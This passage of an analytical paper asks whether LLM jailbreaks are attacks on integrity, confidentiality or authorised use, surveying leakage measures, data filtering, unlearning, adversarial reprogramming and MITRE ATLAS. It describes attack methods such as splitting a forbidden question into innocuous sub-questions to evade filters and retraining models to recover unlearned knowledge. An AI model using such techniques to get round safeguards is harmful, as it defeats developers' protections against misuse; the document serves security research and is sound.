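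That assumption fails for language models. Nobody can verify that a large model will follow its developer's rules on every input, and the 2025 edition notes that formal verification would need further research before it could handle models this large. A chatbot can therefore break its rules even if nobody has altered it. This means the two meanings, which gave similar results for a verified program, give different results for a jailbreak.

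Biba's idea of modification covered more than tampering with files. He counted supplying false data to a program as a possible threat to its integrity, and he treated any request for service as a special case of modification, because it changes the state of the program that receives it. On this view, a jailbreak prompt modifies the running conversation. That alone would not make it an integrity attack, because every innocent message modifies the conversation too, and we would again need the developer's rules to determine which changes are improper.

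The second classic source is a 1987 paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting held that October to discuss their ideas, summarises the argument. Clark and Wilson thought that security research had favoured the confidentiality that the defence establishment wanted over the integrity that businesses needed. They proposed a policy under which staff could change records only through procedures that keep them consistent (well-formed transactions), no one person could control a whole transaction (separation of duties), and the system would record who did what (an audit trail).

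These controls are partly aimed at people who have permission to use the system, since a clerk authorised to enter payments can still falsify the accounts. This supports the integrity reading, because a jailbreaker is often an ordinary customer with a valid account, and permission to use a chatbot doesn't make every use of it proper. The parallel is limited, however, because Clark and Wilson wanted to keep a company's records correct, and a jailbreak usually doesn't change them.

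Machine learning researchers have sometimes mixed the two meanings of integrity. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) defines integrity as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify a system. It then lists attacks that modify only the attacker's own query, such as adding noise to an X-ray image so that a classifier labels a normal scan abnormal. The paper classifies this as an attack on integrity, while noting that it breaks no traditional rule about access or authorisation. That classification makes sense only if integrity means correct behaviour.

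*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) uses "integrity" loosely in a different way. It says that jailbreaks can degrade "model integrity" and may, over time, embed harmful behaviour in the model's normal operation. An ordinary jailbreak can't do this to a model with fixed weights. It could happen if the developer later trained the model on its conversations, as with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Siva Kumar and colleagues give as an example of poisoned training data. Such an attack would violate integrity in both senses.

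The four test cases come out as follows.

| | Integrity as freedom from unauthorised modification | Integrity as correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Spam case | No violation | Violation |
| Weapons case | No violation | Violation |
| Abusive-text case | No violation | Violation |
| Hidden-instruction case | No violation of the model itself, though the attacker has tampered with what it reads | Violation |

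Rewording a spam message to evade a filter doesn't modify the filter, but researchers have treated it as a standard integrity attack since 2006. So jailbreaks can't be excluded just because they modify nothing. One can insist on a narrower meaning of "integrity", but that is an objection to how the whole field uses the word, and it gives no reason to treat jailbreaks differently from spam.

The narrower meaning does fit some other ways of removing a model's restrictions. Someone who secretly tampers with training data so that a phrase makes the model give forbidden answers has modified the model without permission. Someone who downloads an openly released model and trains it to stop refusing has also modified it, but may have had the right to.

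### Who relies on the output?

A better objection is that the user is the attacker in the weapons case, whereas in the hidden-instruction case the attacker exploits the user's trust. If integrity is meant to protect people who rely on a system's outputs, the spam case seems to count as an integrity attack, because the mailbox owner relies on the filter's output, but the weapons case doesn't.

But the developer also relies on the model. A company that opens a chatbot to the public counts on it to refuse certain requests, much as a bank counts on a cash machine to pay out only what a customer's account allows. A customer who tricks the machine into paying too much gets what they wanted, but it would be strange to say that the machine worked correctly.

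Older classifications also include attacks in which the user gets the output they want. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe "reprogramming", in which someone uses carefully designed queries to make a system do a task its creator never intended. Researchers had made an image classifier count squares. In a hypothetical extension, an attacker uses a photo service to solve image CAPTCHAs and then opens accounts for sending spam. The service gives correct answers that the user wants, but other people suffer the consequences. This closely resembles the weapons case, and Siva Kumar and colleagues classified it as an attack on integrity and availability three years before ChatGPT.

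I think this answers the objection as far as the definition goes, but the difference still matters to defenders. A company can help the victim of a hidden instruction by showing where a recommendation came from or warning them to check a link. A warning is useless against someone trying to get weapons instructions. Defenders therefore need to know whether the user is the victim or the attacker.

A taxonomy doesn't necessarily need a fourth goal to record the attacker's role. The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy already distinguishes attackers who can query a model from those who control material it reads. Carlini and colleagues also separate malicious users from malicious third parties, but define the attack's objective independently of "who is attacking whom". NIST can't easily use the attacker's role to separate misuse from integrity, since it accepts that users can violate integrity too.

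### Fooling a safety classifier

I think the best argument for the integrity reading comes from the filters that developers put around their models. These filters are often classifiers that label each request as harmful or harmless. If a user disguises a request for weapons instructions and the filter labels it harmless, then f(x′) ≠ y, as in the spam case. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes jailbreaks as prompts that evade detection and undermine "the integrity of LLM safety mechanisms".

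Now suppose the developer removes the filter and trains the model to refuse the same requests. The user types the same words and gets the same instructions. NIST's scheme gives the two attacks different goals, but it is hard to see why moving the check should change the attacker's goal. We could treat the model's decision to refuse as a classifier r, with r(x) = 1 if it refuses and 0 if it answers. A jailbreak prompt x′ then produces r(x′) = 0 when the developer's rules require 1, which is a false negative.

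Moving the check back outside the model doesn't remove the underlying difficulty either. The 2025 edition warns that attackers can target detection systems, and that these systems may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. It also cites Florian Tramèr's result that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, which is very hard.

The comparison with a classifier has limits. If a user fools the filter but the model still refuses, the filter's integrity has failed but the whole system's has not. Also, r describes a model that either refuses or complies, whereas OpenAI has trained its models since GPT-5 to give partial answers where these are safe. An attacker may want only a few extra details in an answer that was going to be helpful anyway, and the model can supply them without making a wrong decision about whether to refuse. The set S handles this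 case better because it can allow the general explanation and exclude the details.

### How much the definition takes in

The same reasoning applies to goals that NIST keeps separate. A developer presumably intends a chatbot not to reveal private phone numbers, so an attacker who extracts one has obtained an output outside S. The 2025 edition classifies hidden instructions that make a model return an empty answer as attacks on availability, but an empty answer is also a failure to perform as intended, and it suits the attacker. If fitting the definition of integrity were enough to rule out a separate goal, privacy and much of availability would be ruled out too, leaving little more than the goal of making a system do what its owner didn't intend.

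Supporters of the integrity reading can reply that privacy and availability deserve their own names because each involves a distinct kind of loss, which defenders measure and prevent in distinct ways. That seems right to me, but it means that a jailbreak can fully satisfy NIST's definition of integrity and still belong in its own category, if the loss is distinctive enough.

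## Jailbreaks as disclosure of knowledge the model should keep back

Loss of secrecy is one harm that might set misuse apart from the other attacker goals. In the weapons case, the model contains dangerous knowledge, and the user extracts it even though the model's owner restricts who may have it. On this reading, the jailbreak breaches confidentiality, which machine learning researchers usually treat as part of privacy.

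NIST's 2025 edition defines a privacy compromise of a generative system as an attempt to gain "unauthorized access to restricted or proprietary information that is part of" that system. This could be read to cover a jailbreak that extracts weapons instructions, since the developer has trained the model to withhold them, the usage policy denies the user permission, and the knowledge is in the model's weights. However, NIST's examples are details of the model's training data, weights or architecture, and sensitive documents that the model can look up, and they don't include general knowledge of chemistry.

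It is hard to say why a jailbreak that draws out forbidden knowledge shouldn't count as a privacy compromise. Suppose a company keeps a restricted laboratory manual in a database that its chatbot searches, and a user tricks the chatbot into reproducing it. That is a privacy compromise, since NIST's definition explicitly includes such databases. If the manual was instead in the training data and the model reproduces it, NIST calls this training data extraction, which it also classifies as a privacy compromise. But if the manual was not in the training data, and a user jailbreaks the model into writing out the same facts learned from a hundred papers, NIST calls this misuse enablement. The user may get the same instructions in all three cases.

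The best reason to treat the two cases differently is probably that someone was keeping the manual secret before the chatbot existed, whereas nobody was guarding the hundred papers. The developer created the restriction on repeating what the papers say, and it applies only to this model.

### Forbidden answers from permitted ones

If a jailbreak is a leak, blocking forbidden answers may not be enough, because people can work out secrets from harmless remarks. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made this argument for language models in *LLM Censorship*. They describe censorship as a function that leaves a string unchanged if it belongs to a permitted set and otherwise replaces it with a permitted string, such as a refusal.

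Forbidden content can be hard to recognise. A forbidden text and an encrypted copy of it have the same content for anyone who can decrypt it. Without information about which codes a user can read, a filter can't distinguish an innocent string from an encoded forbidden one, so in theory it must permit everything or nothing. This result assumes that the model can apply any encoding the user describes, which the models of 2023 couldn't do reliably. For computer programs, the paper also draws on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour is permissible.

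The other difficulty would remain even if the filter recognised every forbidden string. A forbidden text w can consist of permitted parts,

w = C(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where C is the way the parts fit together. A malicious program may be made of functions that are ordinary in themselves, and a user can request each in a separate conversation, so the filter never sees w. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt.

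They also point out its main weakness, that the user has to know C. A user could get any forbidden text from any chatbot by asking for one letter at a time, but only someone who already has the text knows which letters to ask for. The more the user contributes, the less the model has disclosed, so a theory of leaks needs some way to measure how much came from the model.

### Measuring a leak

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure and distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants an output from a forbidden set and either gets one or doesn't. This is the integrity reading's test, M(x′) ∉ S(x′), in different notation. An inferential adversary wants to learn the answer to a forbidden question by any means.

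Let q be the forbidden question, a* its correct answer, and h what the attacker has gathered from the model. If p is the attacker's probability that a* is correct, the leak is

p(a* | h, q) · log [ p(a* | h, q) / p(a* | q) ].

The logarithm measures how far the attacker's belief has moved. It has the same value for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, though the second attacker still knows almost nothing. Multiplying it by the final probability gives the first leak a much higher score, about 2.85 compared with 0.03 when the logarithms are to base 2.

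Information can leak gradually over several answers. In a treasure hunt, the prize is in one of eight numbered boxes, all equally likely, and the organisers have told a chatbot never to name the box. A child looking for the prize lacks log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. The child asks whether the number is even, and then whether it is above four. Each truthful answer halves the number of possible boxes, leaving two. The child's chance of picking the right box has risen from 1/8 to 1/2, so 2 bits have leaked, though the chatbot has not named the box. The weighted measure gives 0.5 × 2 = 1. A third question of this kind identifies the box, and both measures then give 3.

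This approach also handles faulty recipes better than the integrity formula, which counted working and useless recipes the same. If an attacker believes an invented answer, the probability they assign to the correct one falls, and the leak is negative.

### A limit on leakage and what it costs

An owner who accepts this measure can set a limit ε. Glukhov and colleagues require the expected leak to stay within ε for every attacker the owner considers and for every choice of questions, up to some number k. Their example of a defence comes from survey research, where randomised answers protect respondents. The system returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise something uninformative, such as an empty string, where

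t = min( ε / (worst expected leak from one question), 1 ).

If the worst question could leak 2 and the owner tolerates 0.5, then t is 1/4. Honest users who ask questions covered by the defence also get a real answer only a quarter of the time, and the expected usefulness of the service falls to a quarter. Over several questions, the limits add up, and there is a further term for answers that reveal more together than separately. Without that term, an owner who wants to limit the total leak from a hundred questions to 0.5 can allow only 0.005 for each, so the chatbot gives a real answer to one question in 400.

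A cleverer defence could do better, but the paper proves an upper bound on how much honest users can learn under any defence that meets the limit. The bound is high only if what they want to know differs enough from what the attacker wants to know, so such a defence would restrict a toxicologist more than a historian.

Glukhov and colleagues present this as a lesson from privacy research. Deleting names from a dataset failed to protect people because combinations of other details could still identify them, so researchers turned to differential privacy. The confidentiality reading can therefore draw on existing mathematics. But differential privacy works partly because a hospital's average barely depends on any one patient, so a little noise can hide the patient while keeping the average nearly accurate. With hazardous knowledge, an attacker and a vaccine researcher may need the same fact,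 and noise would hide it from both.

### What the experiments found

In their 2024 paper, Glukhov and colleagues tested inferential attacks on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark that uses fairly harmless questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They kept biology and chemistry questions that a safety filter flagged as unsafe, and put the same filter around a large model. A smaller model, acting as the attacker, split each question into innocuous ones, put those to the large model and combined the replies. For comparison, the attacker models also ran an adapted version of PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting a prompt until it works.

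| Attacking model and subject | Mean leak, split questions | Mean leak, jailbreak | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 |
| Mistral-7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 |
| Llama-8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 |
| Llama-8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

Splitting the question leaked more than the jailbreak in all four comparisons, though the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be due to chance. It also triggered the filter less often, 0.03 to 0.34 times per attack compared with 0.13 to 2.07 for the jailbreak. A typical attack had about six exchanges. The comparison put the jailbreak at some disadvantage, because it had to get a clear answer to a question that the filter already classified as unsafe. Choosing the right option out of four also falls far short of being able to make anything.

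Later work has extended the idea. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) stays close to disclosure, because it assumes that the attacker doesn't know the answer and needs a stronger model to find it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) applies decomposition to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It splits each of 253 harmful tasks into harmless-looking steps, six on average. Some attacks of this sort have little to do with secrecy, because an agent that completes every step has done the harm, though the attacker may have learned nothing.

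Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, put jailbreaks, the theft of system prompts and the recovery of deliberately forgotten text on a single scale. If each reply carries at most I bits about the attacker's target, an attack with a failure rate of at most ε needs at least

log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. For a failure rate of 1 per cent, that means about 66 queries at 0.1 bits each, or 660 at 0.01 bits. In tests on seven models, attacks that adapted to the replies followed this relationship closely. They needed roughly a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answers, a hundred when the service also revealed the probability of each word, and a few dozen when it showed the model's reasoning.

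Jailbreaks and stolen system prompts can both be measured in bits, but the target differs. The target is the hidden text itself for a system prompt, while for a jailbreak it is a yes-or-no flag for whether the attack has succeeded. The common scale is therefore not good evidence that both are leaks, since a jailbreak's bits concern the safeguard and not the dangerous knowledge behind it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

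Treating a jailbreak as a breach of confidentiality encourages developers to remove the forbidden knowledge from the model so that it can't be disclosed, whereas treating it as a breach of integrity encourages them to make refusals harder to bypass. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them, and their owners can't control who uses them or what they ask.

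In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of them, they first removed text related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed any document with two or more terms from a blocklist, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase to review the flagged documents and restore some of them. The two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training did.

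It is hard to test whether a model lacks knowledge, because multiple-choice questions can give away their answers. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, while random guessing would score 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model assessed each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss of performance on unrelated subjects.

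They then retrained the filtered models on the kind of material they had left out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models still resisted substantially, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. However, the unfiltered model scored only about 50 per cent on the full biology test, so the filter had less knowledge to suppress than it would in a leading model.

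Two later papers use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data, since a harmless document may contain a few sentences worth cutting. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was then about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents instead only reduced performance to that of an ordinary model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing.

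In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and, after every fifty ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical writing to make a one-billion-parameter model match an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about fifteen books. Oddly, filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens here, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million. The two teams used models of different sizes, and one measured how well they predicted medical text while the other measured how well they answered specialist questions. Neither number is a good guide to how long such a defence would last in a real release.

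### Unlearning

Developers can adjust a trained model to remove particular knowledge, which is called unlearning. This takes much less computing than training a new model, but so far it has been much less effective. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model scored 26 per cent on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning, about what guessing would give. After three passes of retraining on the forgotten material, it scored 51 per cent. In a related test with 60 retraining examples, it reached 63 per cent, compared with 36 per cent when a more robust variant of the unlearning method was used.

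*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known methods it tested could prevent relearning once the attacker tried enough training settings. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail even without an attacker when someone compresses the model to 4 bits per weight, which people commonly do to run models on cheaper hardware. These results suggest that unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. If so, the confidentiality reading should count unlearning as one more restriction for an attacker to get round.

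Some researchers try to gather the dangerous knowledge in one part of the model and then delete that part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes this because data filters make mistakes, so a developer must either let some dangerous text through or throw useful text away. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), the removable parts are "experts", sections of a network that only some inputs activate. Deleting the experts and then doing a light round of unlearning brought hazardous knowledge to within five points of the level reached by the best usable unlearning method in all six settings. The other knowledge the model lost was mainly of adjacent subjects, as one would expect from the 2024 ceiling on usefulness.

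A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 biology questions with passages containing the answers, and the models did well. Disrupting the model's internal processing of dangerous topics helped against this, but no defence they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

They also suggest a use for this weakness. The owner of a closed model could leave hazardous material out of training, keep it in a separate database, and connect the database only for trusted users. The 2023 paper had likewise recommended access controls, which give different users different permissions. An untrusted user who got into the database would commit an ordinary breach of confidentiality, which NIST's definition would cover. Today's weapons case differs mainly in that the developer has trained the model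 on the restricted material along with everything else.

### Public facts and invented abuse

Confidentiality normally protects information outsiders don't have, but a lot of hazardous knowledge is already in print. The leakage measure avoids this problem by comparing the attacker's beliefs before and after the attack, so a fact from a library book counts as leaked if the attacker hadn't read the book. But the measure doesn't account for how easily the attacker could have read it. How much models add to what is already public is a separate dispute. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a model finds dangerous material with a search tool, a person could probably have used the tool directly.

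A jailbroken model may simply save the user a week in the library. It may also select and order scattered facts into a workable plan. The second case better fits the view that a jailbreak breaches confidentiality, since the finished plan may exist nowhere else. Still, it is a little strange to say that a model was keeping back a plan it composed on request. A developer also can't list what such a model knows the way a company can list its files. Rathi and Radford recall, for example, that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English documents.

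The confidentiality reading also covers fewer of the test cases than the integrity reading did. The spam case involves no disclosure, and the hidden-instruction case involves it only if the planted instruction asks for the user's private data. This gap matters little, because both cases already fall under integrity.

Abusive text is a more serious problem for the disclosure view. The model holds no secret before it writes the abuse, and a user who asks for insults about a named person learns nothing by reading them. The leakage formula needs a correct answer a*, which a request for insults doesn't have. The user presumably already had the ability to write insults, even if we say that the model disclosed it.

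Defences also seem to work differently for knowledge and behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which developers filtered toxic text out of the training data, which sometimes made the models easier to attack than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness, which don't require such knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) treats dangerous knowledge and toxicity as separate problems for unlearning.

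Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained without medical text can learn to refuse medical questions by recognizing unfamiliar words. But abuse uses familiar words, which the model will have seen in harmless sentences however carefully the developer filtered the training data.

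## Jailbreaks as unauthorised use of a service

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get insults or weapons instructions gets something the service's owner refuses to provide, even though the insults reveal no secret. On the authorisation reading, a jailbreak is an attack because a person allowed to use the service has used it in a way the owner did not permit, whether or not the output was secret or wrong.

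Authentication checks who someone is, usually with a password. Authorisation determines what that person may do, such as read a file or change it. Usage control also limits what people do with something after they get access to it. For example, a hospital may let a doctor open a patient's record for treatment but not out of curiosity. A chatbot's customer has usually logged in and has permission to send messages. The rules against weapons instructions and abuse limit what the customer may use the service for, so these rules are mostly a matter of usage control.

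### What the triad leaves out

Siva Kumar and colleagues define confidentiality, integrity and availability in terms of authorised parties. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can access the system's data and model, integrity means that only they can modify the system, and availability means that they can reach it. None of these definitions limits what an authorised party may do with the system. A fourth property could set such a limit by requiring that people use the system only in ways its owner has approved. The weapons case violates this requirement but arguably doesn't violate the other three properties as defined above.

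*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an "inside attack" as one by somebody who has permission to use a system but uses it in ways that whoever gave the permission did not approve. The usual example is a dishonest employee, but the definition fits a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot just as well.

The authorisation reading also explains the case of a user who falsely claims to be a nurse, which the integrity reading struggled to explain because the model had followed its rules. The model applied the right rule to the wrong person, so authentication failed. Permission can also be the only difference between legitimate use and a jailbreak. If a developer lets only vetted toxicologists ask certain questions, a toxicologist and a jailbreaker may still get the same answer from the same model.

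### Phones, discs and paying customers

The word "jailbreak" came to chatbots from phones. Apple released the iPhone in 2007 with tight limits on the software it would run, and owners who wanted other programs found ways to remove Apple's limits. They had bought the phones and could use them as much as they liked, so they were not intruders in any ordinary sense.

This comparison fits open-weight models best. Someone who downloads a model and trains it to stop refusing has permanently changed their own copy, just as the phone owners changed their phones. Someone who talks ChatGPT into a forbidden answer is using a service on somebody else's computers, and the restrictions are normally still there for the next conversation.

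Copy protection is the closest older case in which a company treats a paying customer as the adversary. A film studio wants the buyer of a disc to watch the film but not copy it. The disc is encrypted, and the buyer's player needs the key to play it. Encryption alone can't stop the buyer from copying the film, because it only keeps out people without the key. The protection therefore has to work inside equipment that the buyer owns and can take apart.

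A chatbot's developer has a similar problem, because the chemistry that helps a student may also help someone making a weapon. But unlike someone who has sold a disc, the developer of a hosted chatbot keeps the model and can still watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and change the safeguards.

Pay television may be a better match for the weapons case than film discs are. A subscriber who unlocks a channel they haven't paid for gets something the company meant to withhold, whereas the buyer of a disc already has the film and then misuses it. With both discs and pay television, though, the company mainly fears losing sales, which is not the main worry about weapons instructions.

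### Making an image classifier count squares

Researchers described unauthorised use of AI models more than four years before ChatGPT. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) took six classifiers that named the objects in photographs and made them do other tasks by changing only the input. They presented this as a new adversarial goal.

Their simplest task was counting. They drew images 36 pixels wide that contained between one and ten white squares, and put each in the middle of an image 299 pixels wide. They filled the rest of the larger image with a pattern, which they adjusted step by step until the classifier's outputs matched the number of squares. The classifier could still output only its usual labels, so they used ten of them to stand for the numbers one to ten. "White shark" meant three squares, and "ostrich" meant ten. One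 pattern per classifier worked for all the images.

On a sample of 100,000 images, the classifiers counted correctly 97.6 to 99.99 per cent of the time. With other patterns, they identified handwritten digits with 95 to 97.5 per cent accuracy and sorted small photographs into ten new categories with 59 to 69 per cent accuracy.

Let f be the classifier, z an image of squares and g(z) the number of squares in it. The attacker needs one function that puts z inside the pattern and another that translates the label back into a number, so that

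out( f( in(z) ) ) = g(z).

The attacker never changes f. The attack works because a neural network combines different parts of an image in complicated ways. In a linear model, the output would be a weighted sum,

w₁·z + w₂·p,

where p is the pattern. The pattern would then add the same amount whatever z contained. It could push the model towards one answer, but it couldn't make the model count.

This example is hard to describe as an error because none of the classifier's labels is the right name for some squares in a coloured frame. The test for evasion, f(x′) ≠ y, therefore has no obvious y. The owner probably hasn't forbidden the answer "white shark" either, but would object to someone using thousands of these answers to run a counting service at the owner's expense. The authorisation reading explains this objection better than the integrity reading, because it doesn't require any single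 answer to be unacceptable.

The CAPTCHA attack that Siva Kumar and colleagues describe comes from Elsayed and colleagues, who presented it as theft of computing power. They also warned that someone could use a provider's system for a task that violates the provider's code of ethics. This warning is close to NIST's later description of misuse, and it appeared five and a half years before NIST added misuse as a fourth attacker goal.

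Training a classifier to resist adversarial examples, a standard defence, made almost no difference to how well reprogramming worked. After reprogramming, one classifier read digits with 97.53 per cent accuracy, and a version trained this way scored 97.52 per cent. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the attacker wants to repurpose the network rather than cause a particular mistake. The patterns they used could also be much larger than the small changes such training usually guards against, so the attacker's goal may not be the main reason.

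Reprogramming has since become a useful technique as well as an attack. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) mentions researchers repurposing image classifiers to classify DNA sequences, and *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) notes that the method can work better than retraining when data are scarce. Whether reprogramming is an attack depends entirely on permission. A biologist can reprogram her own classifier without attacking anyone, but doing the same to a company's classifier against its wishes is an attack.

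### Seven attacks that break no access rule

Siva Kumar and colleagues looked at the same experiment and concluded that the attacker had broken no traditional rule about access or authorisation. In all, they reached this conclusion about seven of the eleven kinds of deliberate attack they considered, including reprogramming, altering a query to mislead a classifier, poisoning a classifier's training data and copying a model by querying it. They reasoned that in each of the seven, the attacker needs no special privileges and sends data to the system much as a legitimate user would.

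The four exceptions are tampering with a model that others will download, planting a hidden backdoor, exploiting ordinary software bugs, and a provider extracting a customer's training data. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe all four as misuse of access by a trusted party, although that is an odd description of someone who exploits a bug from outside.

Their point about privileges was a little too strong for the original experiment, because the attacker needed the network's internal parameters to work out the pattern. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) removed this requirement for text classifiers. The attacker could learn how to transform the input by sending queries and checking whether the answers were right.

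If Siva Kumar and colleagues are right, traditional authorisation can't explain what sets jailbreaks apart, because stealing a model through its answers breaks no access rule either. Their list also shows that an attack needn't involve unauthorised access.

But they limited their judgement to the "technological" sense of authorisation. They noted that the case of the dishonest provider might or might not involve an authorisation problem, depending on the contract. The image classifiers in the experiment also had no restrictions on what people could show them. A chatbot that has learned to refuse weapons questions does have restrictions, so one can accept their answer about reprogramming and still think a jailbreak exceeds the user's permission.

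### Earlier attempts to enlarge the triad

One earlier scheme had a category very close to unauthorised use. The first version of *Internet Security Glossary* (Shirey, 2000) listed the possible consequences of a threat. A table from it, on the site of the American university UMBC, shows "usurpation" separately from disruption. In the definitions that sandilands.info reproduces, usurpation means that an unauthorised entity gains control of a system's services or functions. It includes theft of service, the unauthorised use of a service.

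Shirey used the name "misuse" for one form of usurpation 25 years before NIST adopted "misuse enablement". But he meant making part of a system do something that harms the system's own security, which writing insults or weapons instructions doesn't normally do. Theft of service fits jailbreaks better, provided we treat a paying customer as authorised to get some answers but not others.

Usurpation fits the hidden-instruction case even better, since an outsider with no permission takes control of an assistant that is working for somebody else. This is a problem for a separate jailbreak category, because usurpation would group attacks by the user with attacks on the user, which the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy mostly separates. The spam case fits less well, because anyone may send mail to the filter and the spammer doesn't take control of it.

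Accountability, the ability to trace actions to whoever performed them, is another addition to the triad. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, includes it in its approved definitions and counts access control among the security functions that meet requirements for confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability. On this view, authorisation is a means of protecting a system's properties rather than a property itself, which may be why the triad leaves it out. A bank, for example, checks permissions to keep its records secret and correct. In the weapons case, however, the owner restricts use to protect people outside the system, and none of the four requirements clearly covers that purpose.

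In 1998, the American security researcher Donn Parker proposed that every breach of information security affects at least one of six elements: confidentiality, possession or control, integrity, authenticity, availability and utility. He illustrated loss of possession with a thief who steals a sealed envelope containing a bank card and its PIN. Even if the thief never opens the envelope, the owner has lost control of what is inside.

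Possession or control seems the most likely element to cover the weapons case, but control would have to include control over each answer, which is much broader than Parker's example suggests. Someone who steals a model's weights ends the developer's exclusive possession of them, even if the thief never runs the model. A jailbreaker doesn't take the model, and the developer can still retrain it or switch it off.

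The other elements fit worse. Authenticity concerns whether information is genuine and true, and working instructions may be both. Utility is the usefulness of information, and the jailbreaker wants a useful answer. Parker defined integrity as being whole and unimpaired but "not necessarily correct", so a jailbroken model's incorrect behaviour doesn't easily count as an integrity failure in his scheme. That leaves confidentiality, which has the problems described in the previous section and doesn't help classify abusive text.

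Parker doubled the triad to six elements, but all six are properties of information, and none obviously covers the weapons case. That case might be a counterexample to his claim that the six cover every breach, or it might not be a breach of information security at all.

### MITRE's two placements

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI, sorts techniques by tactic, which is what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage of an attack. The July 2026 version puts "LLM Jailbreak" under two of its sixteen tactics, Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation.

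Privilege escalation is the MITRE tactic closest to the authorisation reading. It means gaining higher-level permissions, as when an ordinary user of a computer becomes its administrator. But MITRE applies it to jailbreaks that make a model use tools or take actions for the attacker, and puts jailbreaks that produce harmful content under Defense Evasion. The weapons and abusive-text cases belong in that second group, so MITRE's catalogue supports the authorisation reading less than it first appears to.

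Defense Evasion isn't an exact fit either. MITRE defines it as trying to avoid detection by security software that uses AI. A person in the weapons case may have to avoid detection by a filter, but they mainly want the model to answer. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, split this tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April. ATLAS still had the single tactic in July. Judging by the names alone, a jailbreak seems closer to impairing a defence than to hiding from it.

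MITRE's ATLAS at least separates the hidden-instruction case from the jailbreaks. It puts prompt injection under Execution, which covers running malicious code.

The concept of privilege escalation fits AI agents well. Suppose a shop's assistant can issue refunds and its customers can't. A customer who gets the assistant to issue one has used the assistant's permission. MITRE describes this possibility, noting that agents may have tools their users can't reach directly. The usual remedy would work here, because ordinary software could check each refund against the customer's order, whatever the assistant's output.

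This remedy works much less well for text. The model has no separate tool for writing weapons instructions that the owner could lock, since it writes them the same way it writes a soup recipe. The owner can add a filter, but the filter has to classify text by its meaning, and an attacker may be able to get around it too.

Escalation also implies that a higher level exists. Someone who becomes a computer's administrator gains an existing role that somebody else may legitimately hold. In the weapons case, the owner may not allow any customer, however trusted, to have the answer. If so, the attacker has got round a prohibition that applies to everyone, and "escalation" seems a poor description of that.

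### Is a tendency to refuse a limit on permission?

The user in the weapons case has a valid account and sends messages in the normal way, without gaining access to another person's account or changing a setting. The only barrier is the model's learned tendency to refuse, and in this case the model doesn't refuse. Siva Kumar and colleagues might well say that the user hasn't exceeded any technical permission.

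The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy provides a reply, because it counts refusal training and system prompts as technical restrictions. They are still restrictions even if they are unreliable. A user who has to disguise a request to get an answer probably knows that the owner didn't mean to provide it.

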